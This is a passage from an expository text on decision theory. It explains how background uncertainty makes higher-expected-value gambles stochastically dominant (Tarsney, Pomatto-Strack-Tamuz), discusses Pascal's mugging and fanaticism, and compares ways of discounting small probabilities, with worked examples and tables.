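Now add the background and pick any level x that the total might reach. The gamble can affect whether the total reaches x in only two ways:

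- It wins, and the background lies between x − 2 and x. The two extra lives then lift the total to x or above.
- It loses, and the background lies between x and x + 1. The death then pulls the total below x.

Winning and losing each have probability ½, whatever the background. The gamble therefore gives the better chance of reaching x when

½ × P(x − 2 ≤ background < x) > ½ × P(x ≤ background < x + 1)

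If this holds at every x, the gamble dominates. The window on the left is twice as wide as the one on the right, so the inequality can fail only where the background density rises so steeply that its average just above x is at least twice its average just below x.

A Laplace distribution makes the calculation easy. Its density, e^(−|x|/b)/(2b), is two exponential curves placed back to back, and a larger scale b makes it wider. With b = 10, half of the probability lies within about seven lives of the center.

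| Total value to reach | Chance if the agent does nothing | Chance if it takes the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 93.23% | 93.49% |
| 0 | 50.00% | 52.15% |
| 20 | 6.77% | 7.19% |

At a level of 0, for example, the possibility of winning adds 4.53 percentage points and the possibility of losing takes away 2.38. The increase is larger than the decrease at every other level too.

Even a very cautious agent has to accept this gamble, despite the one-in-two chance that it kills someone. Consider an agent that cares only about whether the total reaches some critical level. If it knew that the background was exactly at that level, it would refuse, because a single death would be disastrous and two extra lives would be worth nothing. But it doesn't know where the background is. A loss matters only if the background is less than one unit above the critical level, whereas a win matters if the background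 is up to two units below it. Any utility function that rises with total value behaves like a mixture of many such critical levels, so the same reasoning applies, provided the expected utilities are finite.

### A general sufficient condition

Tarsney generalizes this reasoning to any two options A and B with finitely many foreground outcomes. For each foreground value x, let

Δ(x) = P(A yields at least x) − P(B yields at least x)

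Where Δ is positive, A has the better chance of reaching x, and where it is negative, B does. The condition uses three quantities:

- U, the upside, is the total area under Δ where it is positive.
- D, the downside, is the total area between Δ and zero where it is negative. U − D is exactly the amount by which A's expected value exceeds B's.
- The rate is the largest ratio between the background densities at any two points no further apart than the width of the region where Δ is not zero. That width is usually the distance between the best and worst foreground outcomes.

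Tarsney proved that A dominates B whenever

U / D > rate

The 2019 draft calls this the Upper Bound Theorem, and later versions call it the Sufficiency Theorem.

For any total x, an option with background y reaches x only if its foreground value is at least x − y. Choosing A instead of B therefore changes the chance of reaching x by the average of Δ(x − y) over all backgrounds y, weighted by β(y). Some backgrounds contribute gains and others losses, and in the worst case every loss falls where the density is highest and every gain where it is lowest. But all of these backgrounds lie within one stretch of the curve, where densities differ by at most a factor equal to the rate, so the weighting can reduce the ratio of gains to losses from U/D to no less than (U/D)/rate. If that is still above 1, A has the better chance of reaching x. The same argument applies to every x, so A stochastically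 dominates B.

For the gamble against doing nothing, Δ is −½ between −1 and 0 and +½ between 0 and 2, so U = 1, D = ½ and U/D = 2. The region is three units wide, and a Laplace density changes by a factor of at most e^(3/b) over that distance. The theorem guarantees dominance if e^(3/b) < 2, which holds when b is above about 4.33.

### How much background is enough?

The theorem's worst case assumes that all the losses fall where the density is highest, which is too pessimistic for this gamble. The exact requirement comes from the left tail, where the density rises toward the center, so the window for losses holds the most probability relative to the window for gains.

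For x at or below −1, both windows lie in the left half of the curve, where the chance that the background is below x is ½e^(x/b). Write q for e^(1/b), the factor by which the density rises per unit. Then

P(x ≤ background < x + 1) = ½e^(x/b) × (q − 1)

P(x − 2 ≤ background < x) = ½e^(x/b) × (1 − 1/q²)

The factor ½e^(x/b) cancels, so the comparison is the same at every point in the left tail. The gamble does at least as well as doing nothing if 1 − 1/q² ≥ q − 1. Multiplying by q² and rearranging gives (q − 1)(q² − q − 1) ≤ 0. Since q is greater than 1, q² can be at most q + 1, so q can be at most the golden ratio, about 1.618. The scale b must therefore be at least 1/ln 1.618, or about 2.08, which is less than half of what the theorem requires. The inequality is easier to satisfy nearer the center and in the right tail.

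Dominance can also hold when the odds are barely favorable. In another of Tarsney's examples, the gamble causes one death with probability 0.5, saves two lives with probability p, and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is positive if p is above 0.25. The agent is 95% confident that the background lies within 500 lives of its center, so a Laplace distribution has scale b = 500/ln 20, or about 166.9.

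In the left tail, p now multiplies the chance of a helpful background, so dominance requires p(1 − 1/q²) ≥ ½(q − 1), which simplifies to

p ≥ q² / (2(q + 1))

With b = 166.9, q is about 1.00601 and the smallest such p is about 0.25226. An agent guided only by dominance must therefore take nearly every version of this gamble that an expected value maximizer would. The table shows the threshold falling toward 0.25 as the background widens.

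| Laplace scale b | Smallest p at which the gamble dominates | Smallest p that the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33578 | 0.45553 |
| 10 | 0.29010 | 0.33746 |
| 50 | 0.25760 | 0.26546 |
| 166.9 | 0.25226 | 0.25453 |
| 1,000 | 0.25038 | 0.25075 |

Tarsney considers a 95% interval of ±500 lives implausibly narrow for an agent who cares about the whole universe, and chose it to show how little background uncertainty the result needs. But these gambles have modest stakes and moderate probabilities. A separate theorem sets a probability below which a long shot cannot be stochastically dominant, however large its prize.

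### Why the tails must be exponential or heavier

Width alone is not enough. The density must also never rise or fall too sharply in proportion to its own height, even far from the center. Tarsney's condition, called large tails, is that some fixed number r satisfies

|β′(x)| / β(x) ≤ r for every x

where β′ is the slope of the density. Over a distance L, such a density can change by a factor of at most e^(rL). If the agent's uncertainty becomes s times wider without changing shape, the limit falls to e^(rL/s), which approaches 1 as s grows. Any option with a higher expected value has U/D above 1, so enough stretching will eventually make it dominant. No amount of stretching can make an option with a lower expected value dominate.

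Laplace distributions satisfy the condition with r = 1/b. So do distributions with heavier tails, such as the Cauchy, whose density falls roughly as the inverse square of the distance from the center. But heavier tails do not necessarily make dominance easier. With a Cauchy background that has the same 95% interval of ±500 lives, Tarsney finds that p must exceed about 0.25969, compared with 0.25226 for the Laplace. Because the Cauchy has so much probability in its far tails, it must have a narrower peak to give the same interval, and its density is steepest on the sides of that peak.

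A normal distribution fails the condition. At a distance t below the mean, its density rises at a proportional rate of about t/σ² per unit, where σ is the standard deviation, and this rate grows without limit as t increases. The even-odds gamble fails once the density rises by a factor of about the golden ratio per unit, which happens roughly 0.48σ² below the mean. With σ = 10, that is about 48 units below the mean. For any level lower than that, doing nothing gives a better chance of reaching it. Doubling σ moves the point of failure to about 192 units below the mean, but the gamble still fails beyond it.

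A normal background with σ = 10 has less than a one-in-a-million chance of falling below −48, so the difference would hardly matter to most agents. But dominance has to hold at every level, and an agent that cared enough about avoiding totals that low could reasonably refuse the bet.

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, give an argument that rules out every background with sufficiently thin tails at once. Applied to this gamble, it considers agents with utility −e^(−tx), where a higher t means more caution. Because the background is independent of the gamble,

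E[e^(−t)] = E[e^(−t × background)] × E[e^(−t × gamble)]

where E stands for the expected value. Doing nothing leaves only the background factor. If that factor is finite, it cancels from the comparison, and the agent judges the gamble exactly as it would with no background at all. The gamble's own factor is ½e^(−2t) + ½e^t, which is greater than 1 whenever t is above about 0.481. Agents that cautious refuse the gamble.

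For a normal background, the factor is finite at every t, so some agents always refuse the gamble and it can't be dominant. For a Laplace background, the factor is infinite once t reaches 1/b. If b is at least 2.08, every agent cautious enough to refuse the gamble has an expected utility of minus infinity whatever it does, so it has no grounds for preferring to do nothing. Unanimity therefore depends partly on these agents being unable to compare the two options by expected utility.

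The left tail matters here because the gamble's worst outcome is worse than doing nothing. The right tail matters when the option with the higher expected value has the lower best outcome, as when a safe bet has a higher expected value than a long shot.

### Is anyone's uncertainty like this?

Tarsney offers three reasons to think that uncertainty about the total value in the universe has large tails. One is that thin tails require implausible confidence. At some distance from the center, a thin-tailed distribution makes one total vastly more probable than another just one life further out, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish between two such hypotheses.

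Cosmology gives another reason to expect heavy tails. The universe is many times larger than the part people can observe, and if it is finite, its size has no known upper bound. Tarsney uses a prior that some cosmologists have proposed, under which the probability density of a finite universe's volume V is proportional to V^(−5/3). Doubling the volume then lowers the density by a factor of only about 3.2, a much slower decline than any exponential. If larger universes contain proportionately more lives, and those lives might be good or bad on average, both tails of the distribution of total value will be heavy.

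The last reason is that a mixture of distributions has tails as heavy as those of its heaviest-tailed component. If an agent is almost sure its background is normal but gives some credence to a Laplace distribution, its overall background distribution is a mixture of the two, and far enough out the Laplace part outweighs the normal part. This also applies to agents with narrower concerns, such as their own welfare.

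The argument from mixtures shows that the background has the right kind of tail, but not that it is wide enough. For example, an agent might divide its credence between a normal background with σ = 10 and a Laplace background with b = 100 and the same center. With 1% credence in the Laplace, the even-odds gamble is dominant, because the Laplace part outweighs the normal part before the normal curve becomes too steep. With a credence of one in 100 million, this happens too late and dominance fails at around −55, so the agent would also need wider uncertainty.

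Tarsney thinks the middle half of a reasonable distribution over the universe's total value should span at least 10⁹ lives. With a Laplace background of that width, the gamble that can save two lives or cause one death becomes stochastically dominant once p exceeds 0.25 by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Tarsney (2026) therefore argues in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that, in real circumstances, any view that meets a minimal principle of rationality must very often rank options by expected value, but has some freedom in sufficiently extreme cases.

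### The theorems of Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz

Pomatto and colleagues independently discovered the same effect while studying financial risks such as unemployment and house prices. They proved that if two gambles X and Y have finite expected values and X's is higher, some independent background Z makes X + Z dominate Y + Z. The converse also holds, so no independent background can make a gamble dominate one with an equal or higher expected value.

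The difference between the two gambles' expected values equals the net area between their cumulative probability curves. Adding noise replaces the gap between the curves at each point with a weighted average of the gaps nearby. Very wide noise therefore makes this average favor X, the gamble with the higher expected value, near the center, but it is harder to make it favor X everywhere. Pomatto and colleagues start with wide normal noise and occasionally add further random terms, built from the gaps that still favor the other gamble. These additions can be arbitrarily rare, so the background can be almost indistinguishable from a normal distribution and still have thick enough tails.

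In one example, a gamble wins $12 or loses $10 at even odds. A background that makes taking this gamble stochastically dominant is normal with a standard deviation of $3,500 in 99% of cases, and has an overall standard deviation of $3,525. The same background may not work for another pair of gambles, but a single background with a standard deviation of $3,000 is enough for all pairs that pay between −$10 and $10 and differ by at least $1 in expected value.

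A second theorem concerns gambles with equal expected values. X second-order dominates Y if the two have different distributions and every risk-averse agent, meaning one whose utility rises more and more slowly with value, likes X at least as much as Y. Pomatto and colleagues proved that if X has the lower variance, some independent background Z makes X + Z second-order dominate Y + Z. For example, suppose X loses 9 with probability 0.1 and gains 1 with probability 0.9, while Y gains or loses 5 with equal probability. Both have an expected value of zero, but X has a variance of 9 and Y has a variance of 25. Without a background, an extremely cautious agent may prefer Y because its worst outcome is −5 rather than −9. With the right background, every risk-averse agent for whom the comparison is well defined prefers X.

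The first theorem also limits how an agent can avoid fanaticism. Suppose an agent assigns each gamble a number, never gives a dominated gamble the higher number, and values two independent gambles together at the sum of their separate values. If X has a higher expected value than Y, there is an independent gamble Z for which X + Z dominates Y + Z, so the agent values X + Z at least as highly as Y + Z. Subtracting the value of Z from both sides, it must value X at least as highly as Y. Pomatto and colleagues use this to prove that if the agent assigns a sure gain of 1 the value 1, it must value every gamble at its expected value, at least among gambles whose averages, variances and higher moments are all finite. The stranger's offer in Pascal's mugging is such a gamble, so this agent would pay. To respect dominance and avoid fanaticism, an agent has to let the value of a gamble depend on the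 other gambles it faces.

Pomatto and colleagues start from two gambles and construct a background that makes one stochastically dominate the other. This shows that such a background exists, but not that any agent has it. Tarsney starts from the agent's background and gives a condition for checking whether one option dominates another. But his theorem covers only finitely many foreground outcomes, while Pomatto and colleagues' results allow infinitely many and extend to second-order dominance.

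*Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact condition for when background uncertainty makes taking a bounded gamble with positive expected value stochastically dominate doing nothing. The exponential size S of a background is 1 divided by the steepest proportional rise in its density. The riskiness R of a gamble X is the positive number for which E[e^(−X/R)] = 1. Taking the gamble is dominant exactly when R is no greater than S. For Tarsney's even-odds gamble R is about 2.08, and for a Laplace background S equals b, so this agrees with the calculation from the left tail. For the gamble that wins $12 or loses $10, a Laplace background with a standard deviation of about $85 is enough, compared with $3,525 in the earlier construction.

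Mu and colleagues also show that a normal background can make the better bet dominant if the total has a floor. Every option is certain to reach the floor, so the options don't differ at the levels below it, where a normal background would otherwise prevent dominance. With σ = 10, Tarsney's gamble dominates if the total can never fall more than about 46 below the background's mean.

People often refuse gambles that, by these results, they should accept. In an earlier survey that Mu and colleagues cite, 71% of a US bank's clients, whose median wealth exceeded $10 million, turned down a hypothetical even-odds gamble to win $550 or lose $500. If a client's other wealth follows a Laplace distribution, accepting the gamble stochastically dominates refusing it once the standard deviation of that wealth reaches $7,784. A $100,000 holding in a stock index fund has a standard deviation of about $15,000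 over a year. Mu and colleagues conclude that people who refuse such gambles either violate stochastic dominance or judge each gamble in isolation from the risks they already face.

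## When does stochastic dominance leave a long shot optional?

Background uncertainty makes an agent accept many gambles it could otherwise refuse, but not every long shot. Tarsney proved that, for any given background, a long shot with a low enough chance of paying off cannot dominate a safe bet, however large the prize. An agent guided by dominance alone may then choose either.

### Why a larger prize stops helping

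Suppose a safe bet saves s lives for certain and a long shot saves V lives with probability p. Pick any total x. If the background reaches x by itself, both options reach it too, so they differ only when the background falls short. The safe bet makes up the shortfall if it is no more than s. The long shot makes it up with probability p, provided the shortfall is no more than V. For the long shot to have at least as good a chance of reaching x,

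p × P(x − V ≤ background < x) ≥ P(x − s ≤ background < x)

Raising V widens the window on the left, but the probability of falling in a window can't exceed 1, so the left side never exceeds p. The right side doesn't depend on V. If the background has a probability greater than p of falling in some window s lives wide, the long shot fails the condition there, however large the prize.

Tarsney's general result covers any two options A and B. The 2019 draft calls it the Lower Bound Theorem, and later versions call it the Necessity Theorem. As before, Δ(x) is A's chance of yielding at least x minus B's, leaving the background out, and β is the background density. Let Δ⁻(x) be the size of A's deficit where Δ is negative, and zero elsewhere. Then A can dominate B only if

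max Δ(x) > max over z of ∫ Δ⁻(z − y) β(y) dy

The left side is an upper bound on how much A's advantages can raise the chance of reaching any total. The right side is the most that A's disadvantages lower the chance of reaching some total z.

Tarsney then makes a gamble more extreme by dividing the probability of a prize by c and multiplying the prize by c, which keeps the expected value the same. As c grows, the left side shrinks toward zero and the right side does not, so dominance must eventually fail. For the gamble that causes one death with probability 0.5, against a Laplace background with b = 166.9, the minimum winning chance for dominance is less than 1% above the break-even chance when the prize is two lives. When the prize is 2,000 lives, the break-even chance is 0.00025 and the minimum for dominance is about 0.0030, twelve times as high.

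### One life for certain against a quadrillion

With a Laplace background, the exact threshold for a long shot against a safe bet comes from the left half of the curve, as it did for the even-odds gamble. There,

P(x − s ≤ background < x) = ½e^(x/b) × (1 − e^(−s/b))

P(x − V ≤ background < x) = ½e^(x/b) × (1 − e^(−V/b))

The factor ½e^(x/b) cancels, and the long shot dominates when

p ≥ (1 − e^(−s/b)) / (1 − e^(−V/b))

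The requirement is weaker at higher totals, because the narrow window lies at the top end of the wide one and holds a smaller share of its probability once the density stops rising.

The function 1 − e^(−z) is close to z when z is small and close to 1 when z is large. If the prize is far below b, the threshold is therefore close to s/V, the probability at which the two expected values are equal. If the prize is far above b and the sure gain is far below b, the threshold is close to s/b, which doesn't depend on the size of the prize.

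Suppose the safe bet saves one life, the long shot offers 10¹⁵ lives, and b is 10⁹. The numerator is 1 − e^(−0.000000001), which is almost exactly 10⁻⁹, and the denominator is 1 − e^(−1,000,000), which is almost exactly 1. The long shot therefore dominates once its chance reaches about 10⁻⁹, although its expected value exceeds the safe bet's at any chance above 10⁻¹⁵. At a chance of 10⁻¹⁰, the long shot saves 100,000 lives in expectation, but the agent may still choose to save the one life. The table keeps s and b fixed and varies the prize.

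| Prize V | Chance at which expected values are equal | Chance at which the long shot dominates | Expected lives at that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.0005 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0005 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.05 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 1.58 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.58 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 10 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 million |
| 10⁵² | 10⁻⁵² | 1.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁴³ |

The Necessity Theorem alone would give a limit of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, half the true figure, because it uses the long shot's full chance p at the peak of the curve, even though the background alone reaches the total about half the time there.

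Even when the prize V is infinite, the long shot dominates only sure gains no larger than −b × ln(1 − p), so the agent may keep any larger sure gain. In Tarsney's version of Pascal's wager, with a 1% chance of infinite reward and b = 1,000, the agent has to give up at most just over 10 units of value.

With a normal background, whose tails are too thin, no long shot ever dominates a sure gain.

### The mugger and the risk of extinction

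The stranger in Pascal's mugging offers a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving lives, and the five dollars would otherwise save about 0.00135 of a life. With b = 10⁹, refusing is permissible whenever the stranger's chance is below 1.35 × 10⁻¹², so the agent can keep its money however many lives the stranger promises. With a wider background, where b exceeds about 1.35 × 10¹⁷, the stranger can promise enough lives to make paying compulsory.

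An agent that is unsure how large the universe is might well have a background that wide. A small credence in a narrower background helps keep a long shot optional, because dominance has to hold at every total. Suppose an agent gives 99% credence to a Laplace background with b = 10²⁰ and 1% to one with b = 10⁹, both with the same center. Near that center, the narrow curve supplies almost all of the density. Choosing the long shot over saving one life for certain is therefore required only if its chance of success is at least about 10⁻¹¹, whereas the threshold would be about 10⁻²⁰ with the wide background alone. Tarsney's rule of thumb, that the threshold is roughly s divided by the width of the middle half of the background, assumes the background has no such narrow spike at its center.

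In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney applies this rule of thumb to a donor who could spend $3,500 either on saving about one life through public health programs in poor countries or on reducing the risk of human extinction. Tarsney's cautious estimate starts from a 1% risk of extinction this century, attributes a tenth of that risk to biotechnology, and assumes that $250 billion spent on biosecurity would cut the biotechnology risk by a hundredth. On these figures, $3,500 lowers the probability of extinction by 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. A more hopeful estimate, that $100 billion would lower the total risk by one percentage point, gives 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Because humanity might survive and still fall far short of its potential, Tarsney divides both figures by up to 100, which leaves as little as 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 3.5 × 10⁻¹².

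For the donation to dominate saving one life, the middle half of the background distribution must span about 7 × 10¹⁴ lives on the cautious estimate, or 3 × 10¹¹ on the hopeful one. Uncertainty about the welfare of past humans amounts to billions of lives. Past vertebrates add far more uncertainty, because they were much more numerous, nobody knows whether their lives were good on balance, and Tarsney assumes that each counts for at least one ten-thousandth as much as a human. The total spread falls between the two requirements, so the donation is optional on the cautious estimate and compulsory on the hopeful one. Tarsney thinks a careful analysis would probably make it compulsory, since even a 1% credence in the hopeful estimate raises the overall chance above the threshold.

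Other precautions against extinction fall well below the threshold at which stochastic dominance would require them. At any moment, a person without symptoms might be carrying a new pathogen that could end humanity. If the future is valuable enough, maximizing expected value could require that person to wear full protective equipment to work every day. But doing so would reduce the risk so little, relative to the burden, that dominance almost certainly leaves it optional.

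### Is dominance enough by itself?

Tarsney's most ambitious claim is that stochastic dominance is the only rule an agent needs. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, finds it absurd to leave two options unranked whenever neither dominates, and would keep dominance as a backup when expected values fail.

The theory does leave a great deal open. An agent with b = 10⁹ may save one life and pass up a long shot worth nearly a million in expectation. It may also take a long shot worth far less than the safe bet. By the same reasoning as before, applied to the right tail, the safe bet dominates only when

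p ≤ (e^(s/b) − 1) / (e^(V/b) − 1)

If an agent can either save one life for sure or take a long shot at saving 10¹⁵, the safe bet dominates only when the long shot's chance of success is below 10⁻⁴³⁴⁰⁰⁰. The agent could therefore let someone die for a one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of saving a quadrillion people, and no available option would dominate its choice. Heavier tails rule out more of these reckless gambles. If the background is Cauchy with a scale parameter of 10⁹, the safe bet dominates once the chance falls below about 3 × 10⁻²².

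Tarsney regards long shots as optional, and the theory accordingly allows an agent to refuse the mugger but doesn't require it to. But allowing an agent to take a bet worth almost nothing is harder to defend. A machine also can't use dominance to choose between two permissible options, so its designer has to supply another rule.

A more modest use of these results avoids both difficulties. Tarsney points out that someone who accepts the standard axioms of expected utility can keep them and add the dominance theorems. Their utility function still settles the choices that dominance leaves open. The theorems explain why agents with very different utility functions, including bounded ones, should agree on most ordinary gambles once they account for background uncertainty.

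### When the background is correlated or missing

These results assume that the background is independent of the gamble's outcome. The even-odds gamble that saves two lives or causes one death dominates doing nothing when the background is an independent Laplace distribution with b = 10. If the gamble instead loses exactly when the background is below its center, dominance fails, because the chance of a total of at least −20 is 92.52% with the gamble and 93.23% without it. Dominance also fails if the gamble wins exactly when the background is below its center, because the chance of a total of at least 20 is then 6.12% with the gamble and 6.77% without it.

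The background value and the value at stake in a choice can be correlated without changing which option stochastically dominates. For example, an agent might be unsure how much a fish's life is worth, and the answer might multiply both the value already in the oceans and the value at stake in its choice. Each possible multiplier scales both values equally, so the comparison between gambling and doing nothing stays the same. An option that dominates on every hypothesis about the multiplier also dominates overall, so the agent can ignore its uncertainty about the multiplier as long as enough independent uncertainty remains.

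A factor shared by the background and the gamble is a more serious problem when it determines whether the gamble is worth taking. For example, an agent may not know whether advanced civilizations tend to be happy or miserable. The answer affects both the background value of distant civilizations and the foreground value of saving humanity. If civilizations tend to be miserable, preventing extinction has negative expected value, and no amount of independent background uncertainty can make it dominate on that hypothesis. Tarsney's calculation for the donor leaves out this connection.

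An agent with a narrow task may have hardly any relevant background uncertainty. A program that cares only about the lives at stake in one rescue, and knows everything else that affects its score, has none. If an agent's background uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1, dominance would let it save one life for certain rather than take a 63% chance of saving any number of people. With a scale of 10, it could still turn down a 9.5% chance. Agents with so little background uncertainty can easily refuse Pascal's muggers, but they can also refuse gambles that almost anyone would think they should take. In Barrett's case, a donor can either save 1,000 lives or fund research with a 90% chance of creating 10²⁷ lives. Dominance requires funding the research only if the scale is at least about 434.

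Tarsney's answer applies to agents that give some weight to the total value of the world, even if they also care about promises or rights. These other concerns belong to the foreground, and on most moral views they are tiny compared with an uncertainty of 10⁹ lives. The answer does not apply to an agent that gives the total no weight, unless its narrower concerns are uncertain on a large enough scale.

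### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

It is strange for a choice between two charities to depend on uncertainty about distant galaxies or ancient history, which neither charity can affect. Wilkinson's argument for fanaticism builds on this intuition and uses Background Independence, the principle that if one prospect is at least as good as another, it remains so when the same known amount of value is added to every outcome of both. Someone who rejects this principle may have to find out how well life went in ancient Egypt before deciding where to donate. Bounded utility has this consequence because a better past brings every outcome closer to the upper limit.

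Suppose an agent accepts Background Independence but rejects fanaticism. For some sure gain v and some chance ε, it judges the long shot to be no better than the safe bet, however large the prize. Background Independence requires it to make the same judgment for every known value of the past. But if its uncertainty about the past follows a Cauchy distribution with a scale parameter of at least v/ε, a large enough prize makes the long shot stochastically dominate the safe bet, and the agent has to prefer it.

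Wilkinson then supposes that the uncertainty is about the Indus Valley Civilization, a Bronze Age society about which archaeologists have much left to discover. Years of research would tell the agent exactly how much value that civilization contained. The agent knows that it will judge the long shot to be no better whatever it learns, but until it does the research, it must judge the long shot to be strictly better. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism and concludes that we should accept fanaticism.

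Tarsney defends the relevance of remote facts with a story about Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist. He can have 100 happy years for certain, or a 10% chance of 1,500 happy years and otherwise none. Either choice seems reasonable. Tarsney then adds a box that will open after Methuselah chooses and give him a random number of further years, happy or unhappy, drawn from a Cauchy distribution with a scale parameter of 10,000. The first option no longer guarantees him 100 happy years, so he can't choose it for that reason. His chance of ending up with at least 100 is 50% if he plays safe and 50.16% if he gambles, and gambling also gives him a better chance of reaching any other total.

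Tarsney argues that, for a utilitarian, happy years on distant planets are no different from those in Methuselah's box. An agent that cares about the difference it makes, rather than the resulting total, can reject this comparison. The story also does not resolve Wilkinson's second puzzle, because Methuselah could look in the box first, and once he knew the number, either choice would again be permissible.

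However, an agent guided by dominance alone does not have to reverse its judgment when it learns the number. It must take the gamble before looking and may take either option afterwards, so it can take the gamble both times. Wilkinson's puzzle is harder for an agent that would firmly prefer the safe bet whatever it learned.

Fanatics have a similar problem. In the money pump with the Blue and Green games, a fanatic must prefer Blue before the coin lands, even though it knows it will prefer Green whichever way the coin lands. If it is irrational to hold a preference that every possible discovery would overturn, fanaticism is irrational too.

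The Indus Valley example also requires a background with no lower limit for the long shot to dominate, since the safe bet would always do better at the lowest possible total. But only finitely many people lived there, and Wilkinson grants that an agent may know enough about ancient history to rule out the troublesome distributions. A commenter on *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* objects that the argument depends on the agent's precise background uncertainty. For each chance ε, some background makes the long shot dominate, but no single background of the kinds considered here does so for every ε. An agent with a fixed b who is offered a sure gain of s can still turn down any long shot whose chance is below about s/b.

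### Options without an expected value

If the background value follows a Cauchy distribution, the expected total is undefined. The distribution's tails are so heavy that its positive values contribute an infinite amount to the expectation and its negative values contribute an infinite amount in the other direction. Adding a finite gamble leaves the expectation undefined, so an agent that maximizes the expected total cannot rank saving a life above doing nothing. An agent that uses stochastic dominance can, because saving the life raises the chance that the total reaches any given level.

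Tarsney lists other cases in which dominance does better. One is the Pasadena game, in which a player flips a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on flip n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n if n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n if n is even. The expected value would be 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …, but this series can add up to any total, depending on the order of its terms. The table leaves out background uncertainty.

| First option | Second option | Ranking by expected value | Ranking by dominance |
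|---|---|---|---|
| Pasadena game | The same game with 1 added to every result | None | Second is better |
| 1% chance of infinite value, otherwise 10 | 10% chance of infinite value, otherwise 10 | Equal | Second is better |
| 45% infinitely good, 45% infinitely bad, otherwise 10 | The same, but otherwise 11 | None | Second is better |
| 30% chance of the worst result, 70% of the middle one | 70% chance of the middle result, 30% of the best one | None, if the results have only an order | Second is better |
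| 100 for certain | St. Petersburg game | Second is better | Either is permissible |

With background uncertainty, the agent must give up some sure gains to play the St. Petersburg game, but not arbitrarily large ones. If the prizes are lives and b is 10⁹, the game dominates any sure gain up to about 30 lives. Prizes far above b add very little, so the background has roughly the same effect as capping the prizes at about 2³⁰ lives.

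Undefined expectations may matter in practice. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a model in which civilization spreads into clusters that the expansion of the universe eventually cuts off from one another. Each cluster may die out or found new ones, and as they multiply, a disaster that ends them all becomes less likely. The average life might be good or bad. The total value of such a future has no defined expectation, and if an agent gives the model any credence, none of its options has a defined expectation either.

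Dominance settles some of the choices that Wilkinson uses to test a replacement for expected value. It ranks saving a life today above doing nothing if the rest of the prospect stays the same. It also ranks campaigning for better political institutions above doing nothing, if campaigning makes future lives more likely to be good and less likely to be bad. But neither reducing the risk of extinction nor doing nothing dominates the other, because survival raises the chance of both an extremely good total and an extremely bad one. Even if the future is more likely to be good than bad, dominance leaves the agent free to do nothing. Wilkinson thinks that reducing the risk should count as better in that case, and looks for a stronger extension of expected value theory that can rank it.

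## What goes wrong when an agent ignores small probabilities?

Stochastic dominance lets an agent choose whether to pay the mugger, but small-probability discounting requires it to refuse, because a 10⁻²⁰ chance counts as zero.

The idea of ignoring small probabilities is as old as the St. Petersburg game. Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even if they add a great deal to the expectation. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) collects the thresholds that later writers proposed. The naturalist Buffon set his at 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. At that threshold the St. Petersburg game is worth about $13, because only games of up to 13 flips (1 in 8,192) count. Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768, the difference between a man's daily risk of death at 47 and at 37.

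The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have revived the idea. Smith argued in 2014 that rationality permits an agent to ignore small probabilities but doesn't require it. He wanted to give the Pasadena game a definite value, and he allows the agent to set the threshold below every probability in a gamble with finitely many outcomes. An agent who does this might still pay the mugger, because the mugger's offer has only two outcomes. Monton argued in 2019 that agents ought to ignore small probabilities. He suggested a threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, though each person may choose their own within reason.

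Monton's argument rests on the fact that people live only once. Suppose a gamble offers a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 million and otherwise loses $10. Its expected value is $990.01, one cent more than a sure $990. It makes sense to gamble if you could play millions of times, but someone who can play only once will almost certainly lose $10.

Any threshold leaves the agent fanatical about chances that just reach it. At Buffon's threshold, a 1-in-10,000 chance of $1 billion is worth $100,000, while a chance 0.001% smaller is worth nothing. The agent would pay almost $100,000 to move from the smaller chance to the larger, which raises the probability by one in a billion and the expected value by $1. Giving less weight to probabilities just above the threshold reduces the jump, but a bigger prize can make up for the lower weight. Kosonen does not think this is the worst problem for discounters, since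 the agent at least gets a slightly better chance for its money.

### Outcomes, states and tails

An agent can ignore small probabilities in several ways. Each of the following procedures begins with a threshold t.

- Outcome discounting: strike out every outcome of an option whose probability is below t, rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and take the expected value.
- State discounting: do the same with states, which are ways the world might be that settle what each option yields.
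- Tail discounting: put an option's outcomes in order from worst to best, cut off a total probability of t from each end, rescale, and take the expected value.

If two options come out equal, the agent compares their ordinary expected values.

An agent using any of the three procedures refuses the mugger when his offer is the only thing at stake. Kosonen uses a more modest gamble to distinguish the procedures. A machine draws a number from 1 to 100, and the threshold is set at an unrealistic 3% to keep the arithmetic simple.

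| Number drawn | 1–49 | 50 | 51 | 52–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B is obviously better, since it pays $90 more if the number is 50 and the same otherwise.

| Procedure | What the agent ignores | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | Nothing | $6.00 | $6.90 |
| Outcome discounting | The $100 prize, in both options | $5.05 | $5.00 |
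| State discounting | The numbers 50 and 51 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Tail discounting | The best 3% and worst 3% of each option | $5.11 | $5.11 |

Outcome discounting picks A. Under B, the number 50 wins $100, but the agent ignores this outcome because it has only a 2% chance. Under A, the same number wins $10, which the agent counts. The better prize therefore makes the agent value the option less. The other two procedures produce a tie, and the tie-break correctly selects B.

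### A lottery in which every prize is negligible

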